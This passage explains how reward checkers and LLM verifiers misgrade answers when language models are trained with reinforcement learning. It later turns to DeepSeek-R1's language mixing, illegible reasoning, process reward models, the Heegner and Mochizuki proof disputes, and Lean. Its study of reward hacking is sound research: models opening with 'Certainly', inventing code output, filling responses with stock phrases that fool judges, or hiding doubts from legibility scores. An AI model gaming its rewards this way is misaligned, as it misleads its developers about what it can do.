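Suppose the model writes eight answers and four are correct, but the checker rejects two of the correct ones for their format. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. Each accepted answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each rejected answer, including the two correct ones, gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58.

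| Answers | Advantage with a perfect checker | Advantage with the faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, in an accepted format | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two right, in a rejected format | +1 | −0.58 |
| Four wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

The update discourages the two rejected right answers as much as the wrong ones. It also encourages the two accepted answers more than it would with a perfect checker, because fewer answers are marked correct. Right answers still average 1.15 above wrong ones, compared with 2 under a perfect checker, so the model can keep improving at mathematics, but from a weaker signal. However, the gap between the accepted and rejected right answers is 2.31, entirely because of their format.

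If the checker rejected all four right answers, every reward would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the problem because the rewards would not differ. This may happen more often than it would if the checker's errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a checker's failures were correlated within groups of eight answers to the same problem (0.53, where 0 means no correlation), although the difficulty of the problem, which all eight answers share, may explain part of the correlation.

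### Random and systematic errors

A model can learn to avoid a format that a checker always rejects, but it cannot learn to avoid errors that the checker makes at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can check perfectly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. With a perfect checker, two models from the Qwen and OLMo families improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

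When the checker made random errors, training took longer, but the models generally ended up about as accurate. Rejecting correct answers that contained a common typesetting mark had a similar effect. The models first stopped using the mark, then improved at arithmetic.

The researchers also tried a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. The models got almost no rewards at first, but their accuracy rose here too, after a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which misled the program that detected the language.

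The accuracy curve recovered because the models abandoned the rejected form, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see a slow start and no other problem. The recovery also depended on the models having another way to write a right answer, as Qwen did because it could already write Chinese. A model that could solve a problem only in a form the checker rejects would have no rewarded answers to learn from. Egashira and colleagues make a similar point about a checker that rejects every answer in one subject, where training can reach only a plateau.

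False positives did more damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a set margin of the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word, and their accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

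Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the trigger phrase appears before training and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. They tested both properties with a range of three-word phrases. Rewarding a common phrase that goes with bad answers pulls the model towards those answers. The overall error rate predicts the outcome poorly. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the right one let through fewer of them at the start than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

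These findings come from one arithmetic task with artificial errors. With a real rule-based checker, false negatives may do more than delay training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model trained with such a checker finished with an average score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a second model overturned the checker's rejections of correct answers. A delay can become a permanent loss if the training budget runs out before the model catches up.

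Researchers also disagree about how harmful random errors are. Cai and colleagues made a checker accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones at random. A small Qwen model trained with this checker averaged 20.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 20.3% before training and 31.8% when trained with a perfect checker. In another study in the review, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a larger Qwen model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Gupta and Joshi attribute some of the differences between such studies to training settings, including the length of the run and limits on how much each update can change the model.

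### A second opinion on rejected answers

A developer can keep the rule-based checker and send only its rejections to a language model. This takes less computation than having a language model check everything, and the model can't reject right answers that the rules have accepted. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, adding a small verifier called TinyV raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points for 25.7% more training time. A third verifier was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers, but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the rewards.

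Cai and colleagues benefited less from using a second checker. They sent about a tenth of the rejected answers, chosen at random, to TinyV. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Model | Rule-based checker | LLM verifier alone | Rules, with some rejections rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
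| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% |

Using the LLM verifier alone was the worst choice for all four models. Rechecking some rejected answers helped only one model. TinyV rechecked only a tenth of the rejected answers, so two correct answers in the same rejected format could still get different rewards, which may have limited the benefit.

#### Answers on WhatsApp

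Automatic checkers also reject correct answers from human learners. In *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) collected about 53,000 answers from Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor. The 2,508 users were learning at home, mostly in Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, and typed their answers on a phone. Rori's rule-based checker marked each answer. People then reviewed the marks, so the dataset, AMMORE, contains real examples of correct answers that the checker had marked wrong.

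In one case, the question was 3² + 3¹, the key was 12, and the learner wrote "=6+6" and then "=12". The checker marked this wrong and the human reviewer marked it right. The final answer is correct, but 3² + 3¹ is 9 + 3, so it is not clear where 6 + 6 came from. The human mark is fair as a judgement of the answer, but it does not show whether the reasoning was sound.

The rules misgraded 1.3% of all answers. Henkel and colleagues gave these answers to a language model, which graded 92% of them correctly when told to reason step by step. They calculate that this would raise overall accuracy from 98.7% to 99.9%.

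The 99.9% figure holds only if the language model sees only the answers that the rules got wrong, and in practice nobody knows which those are. Rori could send every rejected answer to the model, but that would include the roughly 15,000 that really were wrong. If all the rules' errors were wrongful rejections, about 690, and the model accepted 92% of them but also 3% of the wrong answers, it would correct about 630 errors and make about 460 new ones. Accuracy would then rise only to 99.0%. The 3% is an assumption, but the example shows why testing the model only on known failures is not enough.

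Even rare marking errors can affect a tutor's assessment of a learner. Henkel and colleagues fed the marks into a statistical model that estimates whether someone has mastered a lesson. It misclassified 6.9% of learners when using the rule-based marks and 2.6% when using the language model's marks. Rori also responds to a wrongly rejected answer by giving the learner a hint and asking for another attempt.

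### Correcting for a known error rate

Another approach leaves the verdicts alone and adjusts the rewards. If the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, Cai and colleagues replace each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − f) / (1 − f − m).

This is the same idea as the correction for an LLM judge's average score, applied to single answers. In the example with eight answers, f is 0 and m is 0.5, so an accepted answer gets 2 and a rejected one gets 0. The four right answers now average 1, as they would with a perfect checker.

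The two right answers in the rejected format still get 0. If the checker had rejected them at random, similar answers would be accepted at other times and get 2, so the errors would even out. If it always rejects that format, the correction doubles the reward for the accepted format and gives the rejected one nothing, so the bias remains. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when errors depend on an answer's features.

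The formula needs both error rates, and it becomes unstable when f + m is close to 1 because it divides by a number near zero. A second version needs only m. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by m and the update for a rejected one by m − 1, which in the example gives +0.5 and −0.5. Right answers then average 0 and wrong ones −0.5, so the update still favours right answers.

Both corrections worked well on artificial errors. In the test with random errors, the model reached 31.1% and 31.6% accuracy with the two corrections, compared with 20.4% without them. They also helped when the checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, while accepting 20% of wrong answers throughout. Accuracy was then 31.2% and 31.9% with the corrections and 17.6% without them, which was lower than before training. These scores measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether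 the model kept using the formats that the checker often rejected.

The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. The second version, combined with the rechecked rejections, beat the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points for the four models in the table above.

It is not obvious why the second version works. Its multipliers, m and m − 1, come from subtracting 1 − m from the original rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues point out that, in theory, subtracting a constant does not change the average update, and that the usual comparison with the group mean would cancel it completely, so they leave that comparison out. Some of the benefit may come from leaving it out, and not from knowing the error rate. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, the size of the steps in training.

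The correction can also fail when the answer key is wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers replaced correct keys with a model's own wrong answers. The correction's second version failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the keys helped.

### Stock phrases that earn a reward

LLM verifiers can also accept responses that contain no answer. Cai and colleagues counted 168 false positives, including a response to the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which equals −50. The model miscopied the sum and then repeatedly printed empty answer boxes. The LLM verifier gave the response full marks, while the rule-based checker and Math-Verify both rejected it.

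A 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues showed that a single colon, or a standard opening such as "Thought Process:", could fool a model used as a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that such responses fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. Cai and colleagues cite the same paper but give GPT-4o a rate of 35% to 66.8%. The upper figure matches Qwen's average, so Cai and colleagues may have mixed up the models. These judges are all from 2024 or earlier.

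A phrase like this can spread quickly during training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Seven are real attempts that fail, and the eighth is a stock phrase that the verifier accepts. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the phrase gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The phrase is also far easier to repeat than a correct solution. In one run by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

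Developers have had some success making verifiers harder to fool. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training collapsed in five of ten runs on one mathematics benchmark, mostly because the model learned to submit empty responses. The researchers then trained the verifier on phrases known to fool it, which cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the improved verifiers between 9% and 31% of the time. In another study, verifiers that gave a verdict without first writing out a judgement resisted simple tricks better.

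Using a language model only to recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejects does not remove the danger, because the rule-based checker will reject a bare colon and so send it to the language model. A developer could require every response to contain a final answer before it is rechecked. This would stop colons and empty boxes with almost no extra computation, but a wrong answer after a confident opening would still reach the language model.

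## Models rewarded only for right answers

A developer can avoid penalising unusual reasoning by rewarding only the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model it released in January 2025. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.

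### Rewards that ignore the reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward depends on the final answer, which a rule-based program checks against a key for mathematics problems and by running the code for programming problems. The format reward depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between two tags that separate it from the answer. Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

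Developers usually start by training a model to imitate worked examples. The DeepSeek team skipped this stage because they suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also did not use reward models to score the reasoning, because they had found that language models learn to exploit reward models in large training runs.

R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and the group-relative update described in the last section reinforced the better ones. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. In one attempt, the model broke off its algebra with "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation. There was no penalty for this in the rewards, though a human marker might have taken off marks.

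DeepSeek attributes the mixture of languages to the base model, which had learned mostly from English and Chinese text. Reinforcement learning can then make mixing more common, as *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found in a smaller model trained in a similar way. Attempts that mixed languages scored better on average than single-language attempts at the same problem, so training reinforced them. Mixing may not have caused the better scores, since longer attempts might be both more accurate and more likely to contain a second language.

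*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more mixing on harder problems and warned against suppressing it entirely if it helps the model reason. A training experiment in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gives stronger evidence that mixing can help. Models that reasoned in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean scored higher than versions that reasoned only in English or only in Korean. However, this mixture was planned, unlike R1-Zero's.

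### The price of one language

To make R1's reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. The team then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, the target language is English, and every attempt uses the tags correctly, so the format reward makes no difference.

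| Attempt | Accuracy | Language | Total | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all English | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.7 |
| Right, 60% English | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +0.3 |
| Wrong, all English | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Wrong, 60% English | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.7 |

Training still encourages a correct attempt in mixed languages, but less than a correct one in English. If the attempts at a problem are all correct or all incorrect, only the language reward separates them. An English attempt is then favoured over a mixed one even if its reasoning is no better. The language reward formula only counts words, so nonsense written entirely in English would get the full reward.

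DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than R1. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. The team accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable reasoning.

The loss in performance for R1 itself is harder to isolate. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, gives scores for several stages. Dev1 is the model after it was trained on the conversational examples, and Dev2 is the model after reinforcement learning with the language reward.

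| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese school olympiad 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% |
| Dev1 | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

The large drop came before the language reward was introduced, and Guo and colleagues attribute it to the small number of conversational examples. R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on one mathematics competition and 9.3 points lower on the other. Because the two models' training differed in several ways, the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making reasoning readable.

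### Reasoning that looks like gibberish

A bilingual reader can follow a mixture of English and Chinese, but some models produce reasoning that nobody can follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the research groups Apollo Research and METR both found phrases such as "parted disclaim marinade" in the reasoning of OpenAI models, though the models' final answers were readable. OpenAI does not publish its models' raw reasoning, so outside researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models.

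The post describes a 2025 paper by a researcher who writes as Jozdien. In it, GPT-4o often rated the reasoning of three models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ-32B, as illegible on difficult science questions. Jozdien also cut off QwQ's reasoning where it started to become illegible, and accuracy fell. This suggests that the model had been using the illegible part, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later. Cutting readable reasoning at similar points would show how much accuracy falls because the model has less text to work with.

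The result for R1 probably came from a technical fault. The company that hosted the model for the original experiment no longer offered it, so the author of *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* ran the same code on 100 questions, three times each, with a different host. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for a model's written reasoning.)

| Host | Average illegibility score | Fully right | Wrong |
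|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| New | 2.28 | 40.5% | 28.8% |

With the new host, no piece of reasoning scored above 5. On the questions where the original reasoning was most garbled, the original host's answers were wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for the new host. Part of that gap comes from choosing questions on which the original run had gone badly, but the new host also did better overall. The post concludes that the original host had probably set the model up incorrectly. Jozdien found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but pointed out that illegible reasoning could still help a model, even if readable reasoning would help it more.

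*What counts as illegible reasoning?* repeated that part of the experiment and found QwQ's reasoning just as hard to read. However, different LLM judges gave the same reasoning very different scores, and GPT-4o seemed to penalise text that a reader could understand. QwQ often switches to Chinese. GPT-4o-mini translated a random sample of passages in non-Latin characters and judged that almost all of them made sense in context. Yet reasoning was much more likely to get a high illegibility score if it contained at least 100 Chinese characters or many phrases such as "hmm" and "maybe I".

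These are correlations, and hard questions might lead a model to switch languages, hesitate and write gibberish, in which case the high scores could be partly deserved. To settle this for language, a researcher could translate the Chinese passages into English, leave everything else unchanged and have GPT-4o score both versions. If the scores improved, GPT-4o would be marking down the language rather than a lack of meaning.

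Legibility also depends on the reader, and a single score hides differences between readers. GPT-4o gave one of the new host's chemistry answers a 5 partly because its notation might confuse people unfamiliar with it, although a chemist might prefer that notation. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) concerns cases where the reader is another model, for example one that monitors the first or learns from its reasoning.

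### Right answers after faulty steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it can't show that the reasoning was sound. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and reasons soundly 60% of the time. If half of its unsound attempts reach the right answer by luck, 80% of its attempts receive the reward, and a quarter of those are unsound. Training encourages these lucky attempts as much as the sound ones. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that reward models that estimate whether the final answer is right can favour faulty steps.

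In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often right answers follow invalid working. They trained small language models on computer-generated word problems, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees there and the number of organs in each. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check the working as well as the answer.

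The main model learned from correct working on problems with up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, right answers nearly always came with valid working. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, 31.6% of right answers came with working that the program rejected. More than half of the rejected working had no syntax or arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantities somewhere.

Some of the rejected steps may have been sound. The program requires each step to use exactly the quantities that the generator recorded. In the paper's example, the problem states that two quantities are equal, but the program would reject a step that used one in place of the other. That substitution is valid, so the program can penalise sound reasoning for a small departure from the expected solution. It also does not check whether a step adds or multiplies, so it can accept a wrong step. The 31.6% is therefore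 only an approximate measure of unsound reasoning.

The researchers also trained models on damaged working that still ended in the right answer. They either scrambled part of the text or swapped in the working of an unrelated problem. The table shows the share of problems each model answered correctly.

| Working used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
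| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

None of the working from the models trained on swapped text or 10% scrambling passed the check. Lightly scrambled text is still mostly in order, so it may contain the information the model needs even if the program can't read it. The swapped text, however, has nothing to do with the problem. Models trained on it solved nearly all the problems with up to four operations, probably by computing the answer without using the written steps. On long problems they did little better than the 15% they would have scored by always answering zero.

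In other experiments, relevant working mattered less. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained on swapped or corrupted working did as well as those trained on correct working, and often better, especially on unfamiliar tasks. *Position* (2025) describes a question-answering experiment in which training on incorrect steps also gave better results. The effect evidently depends on the task, and we can't assume it carries over to large models trained with reinforcement learning.

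Puduppully and colleagues caution that invalid working does not show that a model did no useful reasoning internally. Valid working does not show that the model used it, either. A grader can judge whether the written argument is sound, but cannot tell from the text alone how the model reached its answer. Gibberish before a right answer may therefore contain no argument, rather than a sound one in an unfamiliar form.

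### Rewarding each step

Developers have tried to catch lucky answers with process reward models, which score every step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) reports that these models tend to be too lenient. One cause is the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human-labelled solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a single wrong step makes a whole solution incorrect. A model that called every step correct would be right about 73% of the time.

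| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

PRISM, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, trains the scorer on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same beginning, one correct and one wrong. It uses the same kind of formula as reward models trained on preferences. On the benchmark PRMBench, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

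The paper argues that false positives matter more than false negatives. Suppose a model makes a very large number of attempts, and someone picks at random from those that the scorer accepts. If a share p of the attempts are right, and the scorer accepts every right attempt and a share α of the wrong ones, the chance of picking a right one is

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p at 0.3, cutting α from 0.693 to 0.471 raises the chance that the chosen attempt is right from 38% to 48%. This is only an illustration, because those values of α are rates for single steps, not whole attempts. More attempts would not raise the chance. If the scorer made only false negatives, the chosen attempt would be right whenever the scorer accepted at least one.

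This holds for accuracy, but false negatives can harm unconventional methods more than the formula suggests. If a scorer always rejects a sound method, that method will never be chosen, however many attempts the model makes. Training on such scores would discourage the method, and the loss would not show up in accuracy as long as the model could solve the same problems another way.

GenPRM-7B rejects nearly half of all correct steps, but the table does not separate usual steps from unusual ones, so it can't show which are rejected more often. PRISM's own training method gives a more specific reason for concern. To create extra examples of wrong steps, the researchers move a later step to an earlier point in the same solution and label it wrong there. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation states the root before the simplifications that lead to it. They acknowledge that the statement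 may be mathematically valid, but label it wrong because it comes too early. This procedure increased the number of training pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000, so most of the pairs train the scorer to penalise early statements.

There is a reasonable case for marking down a model that announces a root too soon, because it may be guessing. But people also state a conclusion first and then justify it, like the speaker who began "Six don't go into a hundred". A scorer trained on PRISM's pairs might mark that opening down even though the reasons follow. Researchers could test this by moving the conclusion of a sound solution to the front, with a clear signal that the proof comes next, and comparing the two versions' scores.

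Models also learn to exploit rewards for steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding up the step scores led a model to write more "thinking" steps, which scored well, and fewer steps that might solve the problem. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), models learned to analyse the given conditions carefully, then made a wrong decision and gave a short, wrong answer. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many kinds of process reward, including an LLM judge and rule-based checks, on three sizes of model and found none that worked.

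Logic software can check reasoning steps more reliably than a reward model can, but only if the steps are in a form it can parse. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses such software to reward steps that add a new deduction or agree with the solution, and to penalise contradictions. The reward is 0.60 for a right answer, 0.15 for parseable output, 0.10 for the required layout and up to 0.40 for novelty, which here means further deductions, not an unusual method. If the training simply adds these together, a wrong answer that is parseable, correctly laid out and given full marks for novelty gets 0.65, more than a right answer in prose that the software can't parse.

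### Should models have to write readable reasoning?

Outcome rewards require a known answer, but people often want a model to solve problems whose answers nobody knows. They then have to check the reasoning, and even a sound argument is of little use if they can't follow it. Requiring readable reasoning is different from requiring standard English or a textbook method, because readers can't judge an argument without knowing what its symbols mean and why its steps follow.

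Rewarding reasoning for looking readable may not make it easier to check, though. A model trained on GPT-4o's legibility scores would probably learn to avoid Chinese and phrases such as "hmm" and "maybe I". It could do this by reasoning more clearly or by hiding its doubts, but leaving them out would make errors harder to find. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Similarly, as DeepSeek's training continued, scores from its helpfulness reward model rose while performance on programming contests fell.

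Rules about tone can also exclude sound arguments. One checking prompt in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* requires a solution to be free of doubt and lists "let us assume" among the phrases to avoid. A proof by contradiction normally starts by assuming the claim that the writer intends to refute, so a judge that applied this rule literally would reject many standard proofs.

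One compromise is to let the model reason as it likes and then grade a separate, readable solution. DeepSeek did part of this with R1 by applying the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning before it. Grading a separate solution would also prevent ProofGrader's mistake of deducting marks for abandoned first attempts. The solution would have to contain every step the argument needs, because a grader who saw only a confident summary would know little more than one who saw only the answer.

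Testing whether people can check the reasoning would be more useful than rating how readable it looks. Researchers could plant errors in some solutions, then count how often readers find them and how often they wrongly reject sound solutions. The readers should include people who know the languages and notation the model uses. If bilingual readers caught as many errors in mixed-language solutions as in English ones, without rejecting more of the sound ones, there would be little reason to penalise mixing languages.

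## Proofs that experts doubted, and proofs checked by computer

Even specialists with plenty of time can misjudge an argument whose form puts them off. In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a solution to a problem that went back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Heegner had worked in electronics for many years and, according to Patterson in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, never held a university post. Number theorists dismissed his solution until the late 1960s, then found it essentially right.

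### Heegner's solution

Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. A system's class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and it is 1 when factorisation is always unique. Gauss found nine systems of this kind with class number 1, built on the square roots of −1, −2, −3, −7, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163. He conjectured that there were no others. Heilbronn and Linfoot proved in 1934 that there was at most one more (Stark, *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, 2007).

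Heegner claimed a proof that there is no tenth. He used modular functions, highly symmetrical functions that Heinrich Weber had studied in the nineteenth century. He argued that their values at certain points give a whole-number solution of the equation y² = 2x(x³ + 1) for each system with class number 1. The only solutions have x equal to −1, 0, 1 or 2 (for example, x = 2 gives y² = 36), so he could check each one and confirm that Gauss's list was complete.

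Heegner's *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952) was hard to read. Heegner wrote tersely, hinted at proofs that are not easy to complete, and used terms that were already going out of date. Bruno Schoeneberg, who reviewed the paper in 1954, found the proofs unintelligible in several places. Patterson's 2011 review of the paper says the early reviewers made no great effort to follow the argument in detail. Birch's *Heegner Points* (2004) calls the style "amateurish and rather mystical" and says that by 1952 nobody was left who knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate the achievement.

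Heegner's critics commonly said that his proof relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's, and people at a 1963 conference in Boulder reaffirmed that he was wrong. Stark, who came across the paper that year while working on his PhD, later called the claim about Weber's conjecture "absolutely false". Heegner had used the conjecture in other parts of the paper, but not in this proof.

Heegner died in early 1965. Mathematicians took a serious interest in his paper only after Alan Baker and Stark had each solved the problem, in 1966 and 1967. Birch, who had also heard that the paper was wrong, first saw it in 1966. He had to read Weber before he could judge it, and by the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner was right.

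Patterson thinks some of the scepticism was justified. Heegner was the first to make full use of Weber's theory to solve an open problem in number theory, and the published versions of that theory contained mistakes. He also asserted without proof that some of his functions take whole-number values where his argument needs them to. Birch, Stark and Max Deuring later showed how to avoid analysing those functions. A careful reader in 1952 could therefore have called the proof incomplete as written, but the usual reason for calling it wrong was mistaken.

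The paper's other main result was about congruent numbers, which are whole numbers that equal the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are whole numbers or fractions. The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has area 6, so 6 is congruent. The triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6 has area 5, so 5 is congruent too. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves a remainder of 5 or 7 when divided by 8 is congruent. Birch says this work was clearly correct, but nobody noticed that it contained a valuable new method.

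### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four long papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They rest on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which has so much new vocabulary that few specialists could follow it.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that share no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, r is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, or 210. Occasionally r is much smaller than c, as in 3 + 125 = 128, where r is 30. The conjecture is that, for any ε greater than 0, only finitely many such sums have c larger than r^(1 + ε).

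The German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki. In their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), they traced the problem to Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which supplies the inequality that the rest of the proof needs.

Mochizuki's proof compares several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that once one keeps track of how the copies relate, the useful inequality at Corollary 3.12 disappears. As a loose analogy, suppose an argument measures a length L on two rulers and concludes that 4L ≤ L + e, where e is a small known error. Then L can be at most e/3. But if the 4 appears only because the second ruler uses a unit a quarter of the size, converting both measurements to the same unit leaves L ≤ L + e, which is true of any length.

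Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated some copies as identical when his theory must keep them apart, and so had refuted a simplified argument instead of his. This defence is reasonable in kind, because a critic who simplifies a proof may remove the part that makes it work. But for it to succeed, Mochizuki has to show how keeping the copies apart saves the inequality. Scholze and Stix did not find that explanation in his papers or replies, and neither have most number theorists outside his circle.

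The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's institute. He was its chief editor but took no part in handling them. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician in Arizona, has since proposed a repair to the argument, which both Mochizuki and Scholze reject. In 2025 Mochizuki backed a plan to translate his theory into Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. At the start of 2026 neither side had conceded, and nobody had published a formal version of the disputed corollary.

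Heegner's critics and Mochizuki's both pointed to a specific fault. Such an objection can be wrong, but other people can test it. Stark and others compared the complaint about Weber's conjecture with Heegner's proof and found that the complaint was false. Mochizuki and his colleagues have had years to answer Scholze and Stix, and have not persuaded most of the people able to judge. If a critic says only that a paper is mystical or has too many new terms, the author has nothing to correct and nobody else can check whether the critic is right.

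### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Here is the textbook argument that 6 does not divide 100, written in Lean:

```lean
theorem no_six (p : ∀ n : Nat, 6 ∣ n → 3 ∣ n) (q : ¬ 3 ∣ 100) : ¬ 6 ∣ 100 := by
  intro h
  exact q (p 100 h)
```

The first line gives the argument a name, two premises and a conclusion. Premise p is that, for every natural number n, if 6 divides n then 3 divides n. Premise q is that 3 does not divide 100. The conclusion, after the colon that follows the premises, is that 6 does not divide 100.

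The second line introduces the assumption, labelled h, that 6 divides 100, in order to derive a contradiction. In the third line, "p 100 h" applies the first premise, p, to 100 and h, which shows that 3 divides 100. This contradicts the second premise, q, so the assumption is false and the proof is finished.

Lean turns these lines into a fully detailed proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every inference. The expression "p 100" stands for "if 6 divides 100, then 3 divides 100". The kernel lets the proof combine this with h only because h is exactly the statement that 6 divides 100. With q in place of h, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

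The rest of Lean can be large and complicated. It includes programs that search for proofs, and a language model can write the code. A mistake in any of these should do no harm, because the kernel checks the finished proof however it was produced. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, which is the main reason to keep it small.

The kernel has no mark scheme or expected method, so it needs no rule about alternative solutions. If someone counts sixteen sixes, finds 4 left over and formalises that argument, the kernel will accept it. Renaming h or changing the layout in ways the language allows also makes no difference. The automatic graders of olympiad proofs described earlier read ordinary prose, so they cannot guarantee this.

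Lean's acceptance of this theorem shows that the argument is valid, but not that it is sound. If we replace every 3 in the code with 12, Lean will still accept the theorem, although the first premise is now false. To prove the conclusion outright, we have to prove both premises instead of assuming them, which is easy for the original premises but impossible for the false one.

### What a formal proof leaves open

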